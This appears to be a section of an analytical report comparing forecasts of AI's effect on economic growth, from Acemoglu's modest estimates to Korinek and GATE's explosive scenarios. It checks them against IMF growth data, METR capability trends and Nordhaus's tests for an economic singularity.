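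The table below gives the main forecasts in roughly comparable terms. A prediction, conditional or not, is what the forecaster expects to happen, while a scenario shows only what would follow from its assumptions. Where a US forecast gives only extra growth, the per-person column shows that figure plus the trend of 1.9% a year.

| Forecast | Region and period | AI assumed | Growth as stated | Growth per person, per year | Status |
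|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemette, OECD | World, 2050 | None beyond past rates of progress | 1¼% per person | 1¼% | Scenario |
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | Language models of about 2023 | GDP 1.1% higher after ten years | 2.0% | Prediction |
| Arnon | US, to 2035 | Similar, with savings that rise over time | 0.15 points extra | 2.1% | Prediction |
| OECD, 2025 | US, ten years | Current AI, at different speeds of adoption | 0.4 to 1.3 points extra | 2.3% to 3.2% | Scenarios |
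| Goldman Sachs | US, ten years | Automates 25% of tasks, with wide adoption | 1.5 points extra | 3.4% | Scenario |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | US, 20 years | Helps cognitive workers and speeds up innovation | Output nearly doubles | about 3.4% | Scenario |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US, 2045–2049 | Each economist's own expectation | 2.5% | 2.2% | Prediction |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US, 2045–2049 | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% | 3.2% | Conditional prediction |
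| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | US, 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers | nearly 10% per person | nearly 10% | Scenario |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | US, year to 2030 | People use AI for 30% of all work | 15.4% | about 15% | Scenario |
| Korinek and Suh | Advanced economy, after full automation | Does every task | 18% | 18% | Scenario |
| GATE, default settings | World, 2027 | Automates more tasks as training grows | 23% | about 23% | Scenario |
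| Roodman | World, 2043 | None in the equation | even odds of 30% | a little over 29% | Extrapolation |

### How much of the gap is left

The predictions in the table, apart from the conditional one, lie between 2.0% and 2.2% a year per person. The AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect about 2.7%, which widens the range to 0.7 points, compared with 28 points for the whole table. Most of the high figures that people quote come from scenarios, though some people do predict explosive growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, for example, expects at least 30% a year by 2040.

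Forecasts that assume AI at or near human level still differ widely. Growth per person is 3.2% a year in the economists' rapid scenario and 18% in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the 18% applies only once automation is complete. If automation takes 20 years from 2026, growth to 2050 averages about 4.5% a year, less than 1.5 points above the rapid scenario's average of about 3.1%. If automation takes five years, the average is 14.5% and most of the gap remains.

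The 18% also depends on households saving far more than they do now. At today's saving rate, growth after full automation would be lower than the economists' forecast. Where growth speeds up also matters, because if only the United States grows faster, world growth rises by less than a fifth of the US increase, measured at purchasing power parity.

Small differences in method produce very large differences in dollar forecasts. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. To get this figure, it applies every growth rate to the US economy, including GATE's rate for the world and Korinek and Suh's rate for an economy that has already automated everything.

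### A dispute about AI or about economics

Cunningham thinks forecasters' remaining disagreement is mostly "about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks they differ less about AI's current effects, how quickly it will spread, or how easily it can replace people's work.

The best evidence for this is that forecasters with very different results often use the same formula. Economists at the European Central Bank put numbers for the euro area into Acemoglu's formula and got about 0.3 points a year. IMF economists did the same for Europe and got 0.2 points. Korinek and colleagues also used it for their extreme scenario, in which US growth exceeds 15%, but they assumed that AI does far more work and does it much better.

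But some of the inputs are economic. The share of the work AI can do that companies will give it depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on AI. The IMF economists estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains by more than 30% if it halved AI's reach in the work being regulated. Clancy and Besiroglu both assume AI that can do most or all human tasks, but put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and 65% respectively. Cunningham's explanation works well for the gap between Acemoglu and GATE, but much less well for disputes among people who already accept human-level AI.

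### Splitting up the economists' uncertainty

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their survey and found the reverse. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be split into parts that add up to the total. The calculation has three steps:

1. They fit a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts of GDP growth, once for all scenarios together and once for the rapid scenario.
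2. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they work out what the economist must expect in the slow and moderate scenarios, which they treat as one. They drop answers that imply an impossible result, which were 11 to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question.
3. They pool the curves and split the total variance into four parts.

The table shows the results for US growth in 2045–2049. The last column is the square root of each part, which gives its typical size in percentage points of growth.

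| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 1.9 points |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 1.0 points |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5.0% | 0.5 points |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

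Most of the variation therefore comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast, which is typically much larger than the disagreement among economists. That disagreement is almost entirely about growth within a scenario.

The last row is small because it multiplies two small numbers. The figures imply that an economist's probability of rapid progress typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points, and that rapid progress adds about 1.4 points to expected growth, which gives 0.1 points. People who expect AI to do little for growth can disagree strongly about how likely rapid progress is, with little effect on their growth forecasts.

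If everyone in a group expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same spread of probabilities would move their forecasts by more than 2 points, and Cunningham would probably be right about them. The survey result is therefore sound evidence about the economists surveyed, but weaker evidence about the wider argument between economists and people who build AI.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. This disagreement moves a growth forecast for 2025–2029 by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the economists' median forecasts are 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. By a rough calculation, it accounts for about 2% of the variance for those years, compared with 16% for disagreement about growth within a scenario.

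### Same scenario, different AI

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could choose the rapid scenario and still have different AI in mind, because each scenario combines progress in research, software and robotics. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that respondents pictured similar AI.

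How far robots lag behind cognitive AI matters a great deal to these forecasts. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited AI for cognitive work alone would raise US GDP by less than a fifth if displaced workers did not move to other tasks. An economist who expects capable robots in 2032 should therefore have a very different forecast for the late 2040s from one who expects them in 2050.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that barely surpasses people and AI that far surpasses them. It describes 2030, while the growth forecasts go up to 2049. Disagreement within scenarios grows from about 0.6 points for 2025–2029 to 1.0 points for 2045–2049. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force, it accounts for 12% of the variance in 2030 and 40% in 2050. Different expectations about AI after 2030 could explain this, but so could different views on retirement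 or immigration.

Disagreement about AI would be the larger part only if it made up about half of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about effects. That is possible for 2050 but seems unlikely for 2030, where the scenarios describe AI at the end of the forecast period and the shares are nearly the same as for 2050, at 16.1% and 0.3%. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% so that extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance, which removes some of the disagreement that divides the wider debate.

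### Three assumptions and how to test them

AI Frontiers traces the gap to three assumptions, and suggests data that could test each of them.

Acemoglu expects AI to do well at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as computing a tax return, and much less well at tasks such as hiring or teaching. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming able to do harder and harder tasks. Acemoglu's view would gain support if copywriters' wages fell while those of nurses and teachers did not, and Korinek's if pay gaps between occupations narrowed faster than retraining can explain.

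This test may be conclusive only late in the process. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages at first rise as machines take over tasks, and fall only when few tasks are left for people. Both sides would therefore expect wages not to be falling in 2026.

**Institutions.** Liability law, licensing or insurance rules may keep AI from doing work it is able to do. Health care is a good test of how much they hold AI back, because it is a large and heavily regulated part of the economy. If AI use spreads there as it has in finance and technology, the rules matter less than sceptics think, but if it levels off wherever licensing and liability apply, they matter a lot.

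If AI only helps researchers, growth gets a one-time boost. If AI can replace them, research can grow with computing power rather than the number of scientists. Signs of this would include more patents per dollar of research spending, less time from the start of a project to its first patent, and more drugs succeeding in clinical trials. These signs would appear slowly. For example, a drug that AI helped discover in 2026 might not finish its trials until the mid-2030s.

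The first assumption is about AI, the second about the economy, and the third about both, so neither Cunningham nor Karger and colleagues can be right about the whole debate. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics had the stronger case, though not a decisive one. US Census data put AI adoption below 10% in most sectors, pay gaps were not narrowing, and scientific productivity had not risen. This is a fair description of the economy at the time, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because every forecast of explosive growth that relies on human-level AI also allows for ordinary growth before such AI exists.

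### World growth since 2020

The figures below come from the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), published in April, and its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The world totals for 2025 and 2026 are the newer October figures reported by Kurtenbach. All figures are real growth rates in per cent, at purchasing power parity unless marked otherwise in the table, and those for 2026 are forecasts.

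| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, total | 6.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| World, per person | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | about 2.6 | about 2.2 |
| World, total at market exchange rates (April) | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| United States, per person | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Advanced economies, per person | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
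| Developing Asia, per person | 7.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The world per-person figures for 2025 and 2026 are the October totals minus population growth of 0.9%. The IMF's own April figure for 2026 is 2.7%, which looks too high. In the same table, output per person in the Middle East and Central Asia grows by 4.4% while total output grows by 1.9%, which would require the population to shrink. This is probably because the IMF has no 2026 forecast for some poor countries, such as Afghanistan, and leaving them out that year raises average output per person.

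World GDP per person has grown by between 2.2% and 2.8% a year since 2020, leaving aside the pandemic rebound of 2021. That is a little higher than the average of 1.8% for 2008 to 2017, a decade that included the financial crisis. Growth since 2019, which includes both the pandemic slump and the rebound, has averaged 2.0% a year, almost exactly the rate since 1950.

The slight improvement since the 2010s doesn't look like an effect of AI. Much of the world figure comes from developing Asia, where GDP per person has grown by 4% to 5% a year. In the United States, where companies have invested most in AI, growth per person averages 1.9% for 2023 to 2026, the same as its trend since 1870.

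A gloomier-sounding World Bank forecast puts the 2020s on track to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, according to Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*. At the end of 2025, about one in four developing economies still had lower income per person than in 2019. The two accounts are compatible because the World Bank's statement about the decade refers to total output, which is growing more slowly partly because population growth has slowed, and because the decade includes 2020.

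The IMF doesn't expect an acceleration soon either. In April it forecast that total GDP would grow 3.1% worldwide and 1.8% in the United States in 2031.

### What the AI boom adds to output

AI is already affecting growth, but mainly because companies are building so much equipment. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that war is hurting countries that import energy, while demand for AI is helping those that supply the technology. In October the IMF expected oil prices to rise by nearly 41% over the year and credited the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage. World growth in 2026 would probably have been lower without AI.

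Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, shows the effect most clearly. Its total output grew by 1.1% in 2023, 5.3% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2025. This growth comes from selling the equipment that AI runs on, so it doesn't show that AI makes other work more productive.

Much of the AI investment in the United States is spent on imported equipment. *The Economics of AI Scale*, an analysis by the asset manager PIMCO, finds that US imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings has risen by only about $16 billion. Imported equipment counts as investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. PIMCO estimates that AI added about one percentage point to the growth of US investment in 2025. Investment is roughly a fifth of US GDP, so AI investment added about 0.2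 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports.

Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of $448 billion for 2025 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, while Wachter and Wachter give $381 billion for the same five companies.

Productivity would be better evidence than investment. Karger and colleagues report that US labour productivity grew by an average of 1.9% a year in the five years to 2025, and TFP by 1.0%. During the computer boom of the late 1990s, TFP growth rose by about 0.65 percentage points. Economists in the survey expect TFP growth of 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, so even by 2050 AI would add about 0.5 points, somewhat less than computers briefly did.

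The IMF notes that strong US activity has come with low employment growth, which means rising output per worker. AI could be one reason, but the labour force was also growing more slowly, and companies that cannot find workers have to produce more with the ones they have.

### Fast progress in AI, ordinary growth in output

AI has improved much faster than economic output has grown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluator METR reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, and counts AI as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. AI could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and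 harder set of tasks.

Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, by late 2028 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. This assumes that nothing slows the trend, and most employers would require a far higher success rate.

Economists gave Karger and colleagues' slow scenario a 39% chance, but the software part of it already looks too pessimistic. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR found that public models can now, four years earlier, do half of a set of tasks more than three working days long. The comparison is imperfect, because METR's tasks have checkable answers and real clients often don't know exactly what they want.

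It also casts doubt on the inputs behind the lowest forecasts. Acemoglu's 27% saving on labour comes from experiments with AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which could not have attempted a day-long task. But it doesn't contradict Acemoglu's result. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to US growth at about 0.1 points in September 2026, close to what a 1.1% rise in GDP over ten years would require. This match may not last, because a contribution that small could easily grow as more companies adopt AI.

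GATE's default forecast is the clearest failure. It predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, compared with 3.4% in the IMF's October forecast, and the investment that was supposed to produce that growth never happened. This counts against the model's assumptions about investors more than against its account of automation. The path that O'Neill and colleagues take from *Situational Awareness*, with growth of 15% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, looks nearly as unlikely.

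World growth is also lower than in O'Neill and colleagues' version of Korinek and Suh, in which growth rises evenly to 18% by 2045. That version implies world growth per person of about 2.9% in 2026 and 3.7% in 2027, while the IMF figures imply about 2.2% and 2.5%. Korinek and Suh did not give such a path for the world.

Most other forecasts remain untested. World growth per person varied between 1.8% and 2.8% in the ordinary years since 2018, so an extra 0.1 percentage points a year would be undetectable for a decade or more. An extra full percentage point would probably stand out within a few years. Korinek and colleagues' three US scenarios diverge only after 2027. Models of full automation imply no unusual growth until machines can do nearly all work, so neither ordinary growth in 2026 nor fast progress on software tasks can show whether they are right.

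### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

GDP growth might be one of the last figures to change, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) starts from the theory that growth can accelerate without limit if information technology can easily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above 1). In that case, several trends should appear in national accounts well before growth rises sharply. Nordhaus checked US data for these trends and concluded that a singularity was not near.

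The table compares some of these signs with recent US figures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent US figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | TFP growth averaged 1.0% a year in the five years to 2025 | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Labour's share was 55.5% in 2025, and economists expect 50% by 2050 | Slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | Investment grew by 2.7% in 2025 and GDP by 2.1%; the IMF expects 3.8% and 2.3% in 2026 | Possibly |
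| Information technology takes a rising share of the economy | Computers' share of private business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% | No |

AI has most clearly affected the third sign. Investment has grown faster than GDP for two years, but this does not yet amount to a rising ratio of capital to output, because chips quickly wear out or become obsolete and companies have to replace them. The fourth sign could change as data centres start to earn more.

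Labour's share is probably the most useful of these figures to watch, because it should fall well before machines replace workers altogether. At the rate economists expect on average, it would take more than a century to drop below 30%. The AI experts expect labour's share to fall to 40% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, a steeper fall than the economists expect.
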